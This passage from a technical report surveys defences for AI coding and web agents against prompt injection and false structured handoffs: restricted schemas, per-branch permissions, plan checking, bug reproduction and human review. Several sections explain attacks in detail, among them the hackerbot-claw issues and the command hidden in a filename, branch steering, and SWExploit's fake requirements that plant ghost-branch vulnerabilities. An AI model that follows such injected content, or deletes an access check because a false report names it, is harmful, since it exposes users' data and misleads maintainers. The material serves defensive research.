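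| The patch is correct | Does not hold | the agent makes mistakes even without an attacker |
| The patch is harmless | Holds under a condition | no handoff in V, with any plan the judge could choose, leads to a harmful patch |

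## Restricting what each value can select or trigger

Designers can remove dangerous values from the schema so that fewer handoffs lead to a harmful patch. They can also limit what the coding agent and the surrounding software may do with the remaining values, as long as they fix those limits before any model reads the bug report.

### Narrowing the schema

The invented project's next_step field offers "merge" and "run CI", although repairing a reported bug requires neither. If the maintainers delete both values, an attacker loses the two most direct routes to a harmful action, and the agent can fix as many bugs as before. A similar review of the other fields might produce this schema:

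| Field | Original values | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| next_step | repair, close, run CI, merge | repair, ask a maintainer |
| bug_category | 52 kinds of bug | the kinds that the project lets an agent fix, plus "not enough information" |
| severity | low, medium, high | high, or no value |
| code_regions | a list of any length | at most three regions |
| file_index | every file that Git tracks | files that the maintainers have opened to public reports |
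| duplicate_of | any issue number | a position in a list of public issues that maintainers have confirmed |
| related_pull_request | any pull request number | removed |

Suppose the maintainers let public reports refer to only half of the repository's 4,096 files, excluding the access checks, the build configuration and the list of dependencies. This removes just one bit from each code region, but the reader can no longer report file 65, which holds the check on deleting documents. The coding agent could still open that file while exploring the code, so the schema alone doesn't protect it.

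The new severity field can move a report up the maintainers' queue but never down. An attacker can still mark false reports as "high", which wastes time but is easier to notice than a real bug at the bottom of the queue.

A reader also needs a way to decline to answer. Structured outputs make it fill in every required field, so if a user reports only that search is broken, the reader has to guess a category. The coding agent can't tell that guess from a finding. In COBRA, the defence for web agents that Zingrillo and colleagues built, the reader may answer that the requested information isn't visible, and the program stops with an error. An attacker can also make the reader decline, perhaps by adding a confusing comment to a genuine report, so the software should send declined reports to a maintainer instead of closing them.

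Pointer values should refer only to objects that a trusted person has accepted. Jacob and colleagues' numbering of files meets this condition if it uses a fixed snapshot of the main branch. Issues are harder to handle because a stranger wrote the text, even if a maintainer later confirmed the bug. The software can show a maintainer the link to a suspected duplicate, but it shouldn't pass the linked text to the coding agent.

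Finally, the schema should not include fields where the reader reports whether someone has approved a change, whether the reporter is a maintainer or whether a patch is safe to merge. An attacker can claim any of these things in untrusted text, and the project's software can look up reviews and account roles in GitHub's records instead. A confidence score causes the same problem if the software skips a check whenever the score is high.

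### A workflow that accepts three categories

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, published a very small schema of this kind in March 2026. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, give it as a sample workflow for labelling pull requests by title:

1. Ordinary software writes the pull request's title and number to a file.
2. The model may read only that file and edit only one other, where it must write a single category.
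3. Software compares the answer with three permitted words: new-feature, bug-fix and documentation. If it finds anything else, the workflow stops with an error.
4. A final step adds the matching label. Only this step receives the GitHub access token.

A contributor who hijacks the model can make it choose the wrong one of three labels, or produce no label. This is harmless until another workflow acts on the label. If the project later skipped security review for anything labelled "documentation", the contributor could also control whether their contribution was reviewed. The sample also has no category for an unclear title such as "Update", so the model must guess or cause an error.

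Hamsen and colleagues wrote the post after an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, attacked two of Datadog's repositories. In one of them, it filed two issues aimed at a different workflow, which used a model to assign issues to teams. The account injected instructions for what the model should write as the team, Slack channel, confidence and explanation. The confidence was to be "HIGH", and the explanation was to contain a short story so that the story would appear in Slack. The model identified the attack and did not follow the instructions. A schema without an explanation field would have left no room for the story but would still have accepted a false "HIGH".

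### How COBRA attaches permissions to branches

Narrowing the schema leaves the attacker free to choose among the remaining values. COBRA limits what each choice can lead to by giving every branch of a plan its own permissions. It works as follows:

1. A planner model writes a program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If the task needs a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it at this stage.
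2. Ordinary software reads the program and records each branch, the variable that decides it and any destinations that the program names.
3. The planner annotates each branch with the destinations, operations and values that it permits. Neither the program nor the annotations can change after this.
4. While the program runs, a reader model looks at the screen and reports values of a declared type, such as a price or a date.
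5. Software uses the reported value to choose the branch and activates that branch's permissions, together with those of any branch that encloses it. When the program leaves the branch, its permissions end.
6. Two proxies check what leaves the computer. One inspects web requests, and the other inspects calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

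COBRA checks web requests because they specify the operation and its values, whereas the same click might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. If the active branch permits a payment of $40, the proxy blocks a request for $80, regardless of what the reader reported or the page displayed.

An attacker can still supply false data that selects a branch, as in branch steering. But the branch can do only what the planner allowed before reading any of that data.

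### What the tests of COBRA measured

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. The tasks include bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medicine doses. Ordinary agents could run only 74 of the attack cases, because the others involved features they lack, such as approved site descriptions.

| System | Attack cases | Attack success rate |
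|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, in which one model reads the screen and chooses each action | 74 | 94.4% |
| Plain dual-model agent, with separate planner and reader | 74 | 89.5% |
| COBRA | 199 | 0% |
| COBRA with the relevant protection switched off | 199 | 87.6% |

COBRA kept 97% of the plain dual-model agent's success on tasks without an attack. It blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 attack-free runs, all involving branch changes or nested branches.

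The last row of the table shows that most of the attacks would have worked without the check under test. However, the benchmark doesn't count an attack as successful if the constraints in force at the time allowed the harmful action. The 0% result is therefore good evidence that COBRA enforces its permissions, but weaker evidence that a planner will always write permissions that exclude harm.

How precisely permissions describe an action matters a great deal. On WASP, an existing set of attacks on web agents, Zingrillo and colleagues compared rules that list permitted websites with rules that list permitted operations on each site. In one case, the user wanted to comment on an issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service, and the injected text was meant to make the agent add a deploy key, which gives access to a repository. Both requests go to the same site, so a rule that permits the site allows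 both.

| WASP attacks | Number | Succeeded under website rules | Succeeded under operation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent to another website | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Different operation on the same website | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Two other attacks changed the meaning of free text in a request the user had authorized. Zingrillo and colleagues say COBRA's checks don't cover these attacks because two comments sent to the same address can differ only in their content.

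Operation rules require a trusted list of what a site can do, and few websites publish one. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a crawler that drafts such lists for a person to review. Its drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks.

Committing to a plan in advance also makes an agent less capable. A planner that can't see the screen has to predict what will appear there. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% when it could choose each action freely and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

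All of these are computer-use tasks, and COBRA's proxies don't inspect files that a program writes on the local machine. A coding agent mostly writes local files, so a repair system can apply COBRA's principle but needs to put its checks elsewhere.

### When evidence gains authority

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes checks that cover file edits and shell commands. He calls the underlying failure "authority laundering", in which text that was only evidence acquires the power to authorize something. For example, an agent may properly use a log from a failed test to identify the file that caused the failure, but the log shouldn't determine which tool the agent uses, whether a change is marked as approved or whether a second database write starts.

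His system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), checks three things before an action runs:

- **The fields.** Trusted code may let an untrusted value fill one named field after validating it. A path taken from a log can fill the file path, but the same string can't then select a command or a test target.
- **The effect.** A patch or command changes things when another program interprets it, so checking its format isn't enough. For a patch, CXI authorizes an exact change from one version of the repository to another, including renamed files, symbolic links and file permissions.
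- **The event.** The action needs a single-use permission to happen at all. This stops untrusted text from causing extra retries or running an approved action twice.

All three authorizations must refer to the same action on the same version of the repository. If anyone alters the patch after approval, CXI rejects it.

Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with a system that checked only the schema, using 192 test cases. The schema check let unauthorized actions run in every case, and CXI let none run. Here, "unauthorized" means that an untrusted value reached a protected field without permission, which a schema isn't designed to prevent. The schema check alone reduced a narrower measure, the rate at which the agent used a malicious tool or destination, from 100% to zero. The comparison shows that a value can fit the schema without being authorized, but not that every action the schema check allowed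 would have caused damage.

A test on code repositories is more informative about practical use. It covered 400 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 231 |
| Model's output could not be parsed | 73 |
| Patch did not receive authorization | 61 |
| Patch received authorization and ran, but did not complete the task | 35 |

Santos-Grueiro observed no action that escaped the checks, but 35 of the 266 authorized patches (13%) failed at the task. He states that a patch can be wrong even when all its fields have valid authority.

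The permissions are also hard to write. His policies covered 149 fields across 24 kinds of action, and a first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included patches treated as ordinary data and approvals expressed in natural language. He corrected these before the final evaluation, but a project that writes its own policies should expect similar mistakes.

### Approvals that name a target

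*SecureClaw* ties each approval to one exact request. When an agent proposes to send a document, trusted software records the recipient, the document and its version, the channel, and the user the agent is acting for. A policy engine approves or refuses that record. A separate program, the only one able to send anything, recomputes the record and checks that it matches the approval. In tests, this mechanism refused all 25 requests that had been altered, forged or replayed and accepted all four legitimate ones.

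This mechanism makes the system carry out what the policy approved, but the policy may approve the wrong thing, which is why four AgentDojo attacks still succeeded. Three were aimed at a wrong person or account. The fourth applied a permitted workspace action to the wrong object because the policy didn't specify which object the task concerned.

A coding agent with general permission to edit files has the same gap. Its permission should be limited to the files this repair may change. But the attacker helps choose the file, so the handoff can't be the only source of that permission.

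### Checking a plan before it runs

Some rules concern the order of actions, such as requiring approval before a merge. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules against the whole program that CaMeL's planner writes, before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, then uses a model checker to search every possible path for a violation. If the model checker finds one, it returns the offending path, which the planner can use to repair the program.

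Two rules for the invented project would look like this:

AG(call_merge ⇒ approval_requested)

AG(call_close_issue ⇒ AF(call_notify_maintainer))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The first rule forbids a merge unless the program has already requested approval. The second requires the program to notify a maintainer whenever it closes an issue, which makes it harder to hide a real bug by falsely marking it as a duplicate.

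CaMeLoT assumes that a program might take either branch of a condition, without working out whether the condition will be true. This is the right assumption when an attacker supplies the value. The first rule would therefore reject the earlier program in which `may_merge` starts as `True`, because one path reaches the merge without a request for approval. The rule would reject the program even though CaMeL's labels don't record the attacker's influence on `may_merge`.

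Because CaMeLoT ignores values, it can check that a program requested approval but not that approval was granted. A program that was refused approval and merged anyway would still satisfy the first rule, unless the approval tool itself stopped the program. The project therefore also needs a check at the moment of merging.

CaMeLoT treats everything the reader reports as untrusted and can forbid its use in particular arguments. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies in this way. The other six depended on facts known only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. The researchers also wrote seven unsafe plans for responding to a security alert, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL's checks on single calls can't express, so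 the gap is weak evidence of how often such plans occur.

The method can also reject useful work. With automatic repair of rejected plans switched off, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked the plan in 17 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack.

In Jacob and colleagues' repair system, a model checker could verify the fixed sequence of stages and any software that closes issues or merges patches, but it couldn't verify the coding agent's work in advance because that agent has no fixed program.

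### Path, command and merge permissions

A repair system can apply the same principles by fixing three permissions before the reader opens the bug report:

| Permission | What the maintainers fix beforehand | What a handoff can still influence | Where software checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | groups of files that one repair may change together, and files that no public report may change | which group the agent works on | the finished diff |
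| Command | a sandbox with no secrets, no network access and a time limit | which commands the agent runs inside it | the sandbox |
| Merge | a maintainer must approve the exact commit | which patch the maintainer sees | the service that hosts the repository |

**Path.** It might seem enough to let the agent edit only the files that the handoff names. Let P(v) be the set of files that the agent may change after receiving handoff v. An attacker who can choose any v in the choice set V can reach every file in

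⋃ P(v) over all v in V.

If each handoff unlocks the files it names, and the schema accepts every file, this union is the whole repository. The maintainers therefore have to keep sensitive files out of every P(v). In the invented project, a handoff that names search/pagination.py could unlock the search code and its tests, but no handoff would unlock accounts/permissions.py. A person would then have to write or authorize any repair to the permissions file, even when the report about it is honest.

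Restricting each repair to one group still prevents one patch from changing code in two unrelated parts of the project, and it limits the damage when the agent misunderstands an honest report.

Tests need their own rule, since an attacker may want the agent to weaken the test that would catch a bad edit. The project could let the agent add tests but reject any diff that removes or alters an existing line in a test file. An added line can still disable a test, for example by marking it as skipped, so the software should also run the original test files against the patch. Under these rules, a maintainer has to fix any existing test that is flawed.

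Software should enforce all of these rules on the finished diff, not only in the agent's editing tool, because shell commands and running tests can write to files too. The check also has to cover renames and symbolic links, which can make a change to one file look like a change to another.

**Command.** One option is to replace the coding agent's unrestricted shell with a short list of operations, such as searching the code or running one module's tests. Santos-Grueiro has trusted code build each command, including its arguments, environment and working directory, and then restricts which files, processes and network connections the command can use. This gives the tightest control but may stop an agent from investigating an unusual bug.

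The other option is to keep the shell inside a disposable sandbox and let only the diff out. A misdirected agent can then waste its allotted time, but it can't send a secret anywhere or change the real repository. The protection ends if the project's continuous integration service later runs the patch on a machine that holds secrets, so those runs need the same restrictions.

**Merge.** The agent should only be able to propose a patch on a separate branch. Approval should apply to a specific commit and lapse if the agent changes the patch afterwards.

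Datadog's experience shows what this permission can do when other defences fail. Before filing the two issues, hackerbot-claw had attacked another of the company's repositories, where a workflow copied the names of a pull request's changed files into a shell script. The attacker had named one file with a command, which the workflow ran. The attacker pushed a new branch and a harmless commit, but Hamsen and colleagues found that it couldn't change the main branch or the project's release tags. The company's rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could write tags, and prevented automated workflows from creating or approving pull requests.

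### A harmful edit inside a permitted file

Suppose the invented project adopts all of these permissions. Lines 88–97 of search/pagination.py, where the original bug is, contain this function:

```python
def result_pages(query, user, size):
    found = [d for d in index.find(query) if d.company == user.company]
    pages = []
    start = 0
    while start + size < len(found):  # the bug: this should be <=
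        pages.append(found[start:start + size])
        start += size
    if len(found) % size:
        pages.append(found[start:])
    return pages
```

The correct repair changes one character in line 92. Line 89 correctly restricts the results to documents belonging to the user's own company.

An attacker gets the reader to report line 89 with the category "incorrect conditional logic or predicate". The file is open to public reports, the line exists and the category is on the list. If the coding agent decides that the condition is wrong and removes it, the patched code would let every customer find every other customer's documents. The diff touches one permitted file, the agent used only permitted commands, and the patch is on a separate branch awaiting approval. The tests also pass if none of them searches as a user from a second company.

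A path rule can't allow the good repair and block the bad one, because both change the same function. A rule that unlocked only the reported lines would be worse, because it would let the agent edit line 89 but stop it from fixing line 92.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates data-flow integrity from judgment integrity, which requires that the agent's reasoning follow from the user's objectives. Permissions can enforce much of data-flow integrity, but deciding to delete the company filter is a failure of judgment, and the agent was allowed to use both the tool and the file involved.

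The maintainers could move the filter into a separate file that no public report can unlock. That would protect the filter's own code, but result_pages would still have to call it, and the agent could delete the call.

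## Checking a reported value against the repository

Permissions can't separate the repair of line 92 from the deletion of the company filter in line 89, but only line 92 has a fault. A coding agent that treats the handoff as a claim can look for the fault before it changes anything, and software and people can check the patch afterwards. The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Check | Misdirection it catches | Misdirection it misses | Cost |
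|---|---|---|---|
| The region exists and fits the category | lines past the end of a file, or a "race condition" in a documentation file | line 89 called "incorrect conditional logic", since it does contain a condition | one short model call |
| The agent can make trusted code break a trusted specification | sound code reported as faulty | a false claim that a vague specification supports | many honest reports fail the check |
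| The agent's own test results or stack traces lead to the region | a false region reported beside a real bug | a false region, when the real fault leaves no trace to compare | several test runs |
| The patch stays within the claimed scope | unrelated edits that the agent adds | a harmful edit to the reported lines | delays repairs whose cause lies elsewhere |
| A person approves changes to sensitive code | a bad edit that the reviewer recognizes | a bad edit in code that nobody listed as sensitive | maintainers' time |

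A report that fails a check should go to a maintainer, just like one that the reader declines.

### Whether the region fits the category

Ordinary software can reject line numbers that don't exist, but judging whether lines 88–97 could contain an off-by-one bug takes a model. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove reported bugs by triggering them. A model first analyses each report in a similar way, because rejecting a false one early takes less work than trying to write a proof. One false report was that Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, caused undefined behaviour in the Rust language by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The model correctly rejected it.

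The Wasmtime report contained a specific claim that the model could check in the repository. A handoff with the category "incorrect conditional logic" doesn't specify what is wrong with the condition, so the model has little to refute and may invent a fault that fits. The check is therefore most useful against a hijacked reader that returns nonsense, but a deceived reader's output will usually pass.

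### Reproducing the bug

A bug reproduction test fails while a bug is present and passes once it is fixed. Developers rarely have one when a report arrives, so several research groups have built agents that write them. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) produced plausible tests for 28% of 80 real bugs, compared with 10% for an earlier method. With these tests, Google's repair system found plausible fixes for 30% more bugs. In *Issue2Test*, Nashid, Pradel and colleagues (2025) reproduced 84 of 276 GitHub issues at about five cents each.

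*ReProAgent* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) divides bug reproduction into locating the bug, finding its cause, planning a test and writing it. Reproduction still often fails for trivial reasons. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) examined 994 generated tests and found that 435 failed to reproduce the bug, 101 of them because they called the software's functions incorrectly. A failed attempt to reproduce a bug is therefore weak evidence that the report is false.

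A successful attempt can also mislead, because all these tools take the expected behaviour from the bug report. When a candidate test passes, *Issue2Test* has a model revise it until it fails in the way the issue describes. AssertFlip, a method covered in the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), first writes a test that passes on the buggy code and then reverses its assertions. Both methods are reasonable when the reporter knows what should have happened, but they can produce a failing test for correct code if the reporter is lying.

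Suppose the attacker complains that search hides documents from "partner companies". A tool that treats this as a bug will write a test in which a user from company A searches for a document belonging to company B. The test fails because of line 89, as predicted in the report. *Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard by generating possible patches and checking that the test passes on the patched code. This removes tests that can never pass, but the attacker's test would remain because it passes once a patch deletes the company filter.

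A designer might let the reader write and run such a test in quarantine, then pass on only a boolean called `reproduced`. The attacker's text would still not reach the coding agent, but a value of `true` would make the attacker's false claim look confirmed.

### Where the expected result comes from

The coding agent never sees the bug report, so it has to find the expected behaviour elsewhere, and the code is a poor source. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that model-written tests tend to record what a program does instead of what it should do. In a follow-up study, generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. If an agent copies the current behaviour of result_pages into a test, the test will pass and the last page will still be missing.

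Written requirements, where they exist, are a better check on a reported value than the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had models work out expected results from requirements alone. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with what the software did, although accuracy varied widely between bugs and models.

Suppose the invented project's documentation states: "Search returns every matching document that belongs to the user's company." The agent could turn that sentence into a test that tries every number of results from 0 to 30:

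```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("total", range(31))
def test_search_is_complete(total):
    own = fresh_index(company_a=total, company_b=5)  # returns A's documents
    pages = result_pages("report", user_from_company_a, size=10)
    assert [d for page in pages for d in page] == own
```

The test fails for 10, 20 and 30 documents and passes for the other 28 totals. From this, the agent learns that the bug appears at exact multiples of the page size, a pattern the schema had no field to report. The documentation also supports the company filter, so an agent that receives a false handoff about line 89 can see that the filter works as intended.

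The outcome depends on how precise the documentation is. If it said only "Search returns every matching document", the agent might reasonably conclude that company B's documents are missing and that line 89 is the cause. A trusted but vague sentence would support the attacker's claim. Projects that want to check handoffs this way should write down their access rules first, because omissions in those rules do the most damage.

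The agent's instructions also have to allow it to find nothing to fix. In the experiment on bugs that were already fixed, Gloaguen and colleagues also told agents to reproduce the bug first, without saying that they could stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the correct code alone in 65.5% of tasks, almost the same as with no instruction (65.0%), while GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. Telling Sonnet that it could stop if there was nothing to fix raised its rate to 80.5%. Neither model became noticeably worse at repairing ordinary bugs.

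Permission to stop led to more errors when an earlier patch had fixed a bug badly. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 81.3% of these tasks, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6%, up from 77.3%. If nobody reviewed unconfirmed reports, this would help an attacker who wants a flaw to remain.

### Connecting the failure to the reported lines

A real bug can make a false claim look true. Suppose a handoff wrongly blames line 89 and the agent runs the test above. The three failures are in result_pages, the function that contains line 89, so the agent may take them as confirmation.

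Line 89 runs in all 31 cases, so checking which lines ran doesn't show whether it causes the failures. The agent can learn more by deleting the filter in a scratch copy and running the test again. The three failing cases still fail, and the other 28 now fail too, because company B's documents appear in the results. In general, the agent should have to show that a change to the reported lines makes the failing test pass without breaking others.

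A handoff that names a different file is easier to rule out. The search test never runs lines 14–15 of accounts/permissions.py, so its failures can't support a claim about them. A stack trace, the list of function calls that led to an error, provides similar evidence if it comes from the agent's own run or from the project's continuous integration service testing the main branch. A trace copied from the bug report isn't useful evidence, because whoever wrote the report could have invented it. Many bugs, including the missing page, raise no error and so leave no trace.

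### Why a second reader adds little

It would be much easier to have a second model read the bug report, and to accept the handoff only if both models agree. This might stop an attack that hijacks one model but not the other. It offers little protection against deception, because both models read the same false claims.

The value of a confirmation depends on how much more often it occurs for true claims than for false ones. Suppose a second reader agrees with 95% of honest handoffs and 90% of convincing dishonest ones. The reader's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 95/90, or about 1.06. If a test based on the specification confirms only 30% of true claims but just 1% of false ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds by 30. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a test that confirms few true claims can still provide much stronger evidence when it does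 confirm one.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* ran four models five times each on 50 repair tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and none worked. The wrong patches for a given task resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did, which suggests that the model kept misreading the problem in the same way. At least three of the four models failed like this on the same seven tasks. The bug reports in this experiment weren't written to mislead, but an attacker could write one to make several models misread the problem in the same way.

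Foerster and colleagues tested redundancy of this kind on agents that operate web pages. They built two cross-checks for the reader's answers:

- **DOM Consistency** gives another model the DOM, the browser's structured record of what is on the page, and asks whether the element that the reader chose matches the instruction.
- **Multi-Modal Consensus** adds a further model, from a different company, that compares the reader's answer with the screenshot.

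The first attack was the fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the advertiser could supply only an image and a link, the DOM still labelled that area "Advertisement", and DOM Consistency flagged 6 of 10 attacks. Advertisers who could supply their own HTML defeated DOM Consistency by replacing the label with a cookie frame. Multi-Modal Consensus flagged 5 of 10 attacks of this kind.

The second attack altered the pixels of a banner on a website about medicines. The user wanted the natural products database, but the altered banner made the reader model select a link to a particular drug and output an explanation that the drug counted as a natural product. The link was genuine and the explanation fitted the request, so neither cross-check flagged the attack, even with settings that allowed many false alarms. Foerster and colleagues optimized the pixels using full access to the reader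 model, which an attacker may not have.

The cross-checks also stopped legitimate work. On 17 harmless tasks, DOM Consistency raised four false alarms and Multi-Modal Consensus raised three, nearly all because a checker mistook a real cookie notice for a fake one. Foerster and colleagues had told the checkers to look specifically for attacks in advertisements. They conclude that a narrow check misses other attacks, while a broader one interrupts too many ordinary tasks. Using both cross-checks raised the cost of the 17 tasks from $5.40 to $18.37.

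These samples are small, but even rough rates show that false alarms can far outnumber detected attacks. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 bug reports are hostile, and a second reader performs like Multi-Modal Consensus. The second reader would flag about 5 hostile reports and 175 honest ones, so a maintainer would have to check about 180 reports to find 5 attacks.

The result for two models looking at the same screenshot probably also applies to two models reading the same bug report. The DOM failure applies too, because a second source is useless if the attacker can write the relevant part of it. An attacker can write the stack trace or sample code in a bug report, just as an advertiser can write its own HTML.

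Unlike most web pages, a repository has a main branch that the agent can run and that an attacker can't change by filing an issue. The checkers had to judge whether a cookie notice was genuine by how it looked, whereas the result of a search test doesn't depend on how convincing the attacker's story was. But the main branch shows only what the code does, so the agent still needs a trusted statement of what the code should do.

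### Patches that pass the tests

Checking the claim before the repair doesn't guarantee a safe patch. Chen and colleagues got agents to add vulnerabilities to working repairs with a system called SWExploit, which starts with an honest issue and rewrites it:

1. It runs the program on the input from the issue and picks a function, on the path to the error, that accepts text.
2. A model adds a fake stack trace, a fake requirement and fake sample code to the issue. Together, these suggest that the function must handle a certain special input, and that handling it involves code that is in fact vulnerable.
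3. SWExploit checks whether the agent's patch contains the vulnerable code and calls it. If not, a model revises the issue, for up to ten rounds.

The resulting patch contains a "ghost branch", which runs only when someone supplies the special input. The project's tests never supply that input, so they pass. The rest of the issue remains accurate, so the agent can still fix the original bug.

Chen and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Lite with 12 combinations of agent and model. Across these combinations, 71% to 91% of the patches that fixed the bug also contained the vulnerability. The 91% comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved only 11% of the tasks, so it is based on about 33 patches. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 is a stronger example because it solved 45% of the tasks, and 87% of its correct patches were vulnerable. The researchers wrote inputs by hand that triggered the vulnerability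 in 10% to 73% of the correct patches. This range is a lower bound, because other inputs might have triggered it in more patches.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, distinguished hostile cases from ordinary ones with only 60% to 71% accuracy. Rewording the issue before the agent read it barely reduced the attack's success. A security scanner would have done better, because Chen and colleagues used the scanner Bandit to decide which patches counted as vulnerable. But their main test planted a call that runs operating-system commands, which is easier for a scanner to find than a deleted company filter.

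A typed handoff blocks most of this attack, because it has no field for the fake requirement or the vulnerable code. But even without an attacker, passing functional tests is weak evidence that a patch is secure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) used 186 Python tasks with separate functional and security tests. The coding agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks and the security tests on 28%, so at least 64% of its patches worked but were insecure. The paper's system, FALCON, attacks the changed functions before accepting a patch and returns any successful attack to the agent as a counterexample. This improved security in every configuration reported. In the invented project, a similar check could run searches as users from several companies after any change to result_pages.

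*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for patches that look like successful repairs but have security flaws. In one case, the available tests passed because they contained only harmless inputs.

### Whether the patch stays within scope

Software can compare the finished diff with code_regions and fix_scope. If the handoff describes a small local fix in the pagination file and the patch also changes the login code, either the agent made unrelated edits or the handoff was wrong. *CodeMechanic* (2026) found that repair agents sometimes edited places unrelated to the reported fault. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) explicitly allows its agent to change source code but not tests or configuration files. It also has the agent confirm that the vulnerability exists before editing and reset the repository before each evaluation.

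This check relies on values that the attacker may have chosen, unlike permissions fixed in advance. It can stop an agent that goes beyond its claimed task, but it would allow a patch that deletes line 89 if the false claim is about line 89. It will also flag some good repairs, because a bug's cause may be in a different file from its symptoms, so a mismatch is best treated as a reason to ask a maintainer.

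### Approval by a person

A maintainer who knows the project and reads the patch would probably notice that it lets customers read each other's documents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and in most of the rest, agents were the only reviewers. About 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded review involving a person. The share that people read may be higher, because maintainers can read a patch without leaving a comment.

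People reviewing an agent's work don't always inspect the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that people often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that reviewers often missed recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and unsafe file paths, while rejecting other patches for minor problems. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier research reveals little about how individual reviewers reach these decisions.

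Reviewers seem to take more care when they know security is involved. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review and were less likely to be merged. But a patch titled "Fix missing search results" doesn't look security-related, and neither does the path search/pagination.py. The invented project should therefore list the company filter itself as sensitive, so that any change to line 89 needs approval from someone who knows why the filter is there.

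## Testing the agent with hostile but valid values

Narrower schemas, permissions and reviews make a false handoff less likely to end in a harmful patch. To measure the remaining risk, a project has to give its own agent false handoffs and record what happens. The usual prompt injection benchmarks don't do this.

### What injection benchmarks count

Every benchmark needs an event that software can recognize as a successful attack. Jacob and colleagues used the appearance of pipipi.py, a file that a typed handoff can hardly request. If one of their hostile reports had led the agent to weaken an access check, they would have recorded a failed attack. The *Twin Agent* tests have a similar limit because their goals were to write a secret code to a file or to delete a file. While optimizing their hints, the developers scored each attempt by looking for a delete or append command in the agent's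 next step, so they would have counted an agent that removed a security check from the code as unharmed.

Tests of web agents can have the same gap. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides text written by strangers from an agent and lets the agent ask a quarantined model typed questions about that text. On a strengthened version of WASP, whose 12 attacker goals include creating a deploy key and deleting a project, attacks succeeded in 17% of runs without the defence and in none with it.

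The agent's task depended on the content of each hostile issue, to make sure that the agent had to deal with it. If the issue mentioned critical data loss, the agent was supposed to comment "we are on it", and otherwise to promise a reply on Monday. An attacker who got the quarantined model to answer "false" could therefore delay work on a serious bug. None of the 12 goals covers that outcome, so the benchmark would score it as a successful defence.

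Jacob and colleagues' shopping experiment used a better measure. They counted an attack as successful when the agent visited the right product's page and then chose another product, whatever the reason, so an attack using a false review score could have counted too. But they required this to happen in three of five trials. An attack that succeeds in 20% of trials would meet that standard for only about 6% of products.

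### Giving handoffs directly to the agent

A misdirection test can leave out the reader at first. Everything after the handoff works only from the handoff and trusted input, so a tester who writes a handoff by hand gets the same range of outcomes as an attacker who tricks the reader into producing it. The tester doesn't have to write a convincing bug report for every case, and the result stays valid if the project changes its reader.

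The test has six steps:

1. Take a clean snapshot of the repository, and use the same model, prompts and permissions as in normal operation.
2. Write down the harms to look for.
3. Choose handoffs that might cause those harms, using the trace from each field to its effects.
4. Give each handoff to the first component behind the reader. In Jacob and colleagues' system, this is the planner. The coding agent should then try all three plans on separate copies, since the judge might pick any of them.
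5. Let every run finish, and repeat each handoff many times.
6. Do the same with truthful and random handoffs.

Complete runs matter because damage can come late, as it did in the *Twin Agent* tests. Repeating part of the test with individual protections switched off, as Zingrillo and colleagues did in STEER-Bench, also helps show which ones prevent harm.

### Defining harm by its effects

The test should check for harmful results rather than a particular file name or command, because a misdirected agent may do damage in ways nobody specified.

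| Harm | How software can detect it |
|---|---|
| A security check no longer works | Run hidden tests that the agent never sees, such as searches by users from two companies. |
| A test no longer protects the code | Remove the security check from a scratch copy and run the agent's version of the tests. They should fail. |
| The wrong file changed | Compare the diff with a list of files that a maintainer considers relevant to the real bug. |
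| A forbidden command ran | Search the sandbox's log, including attempts that the sandbox blocked. |
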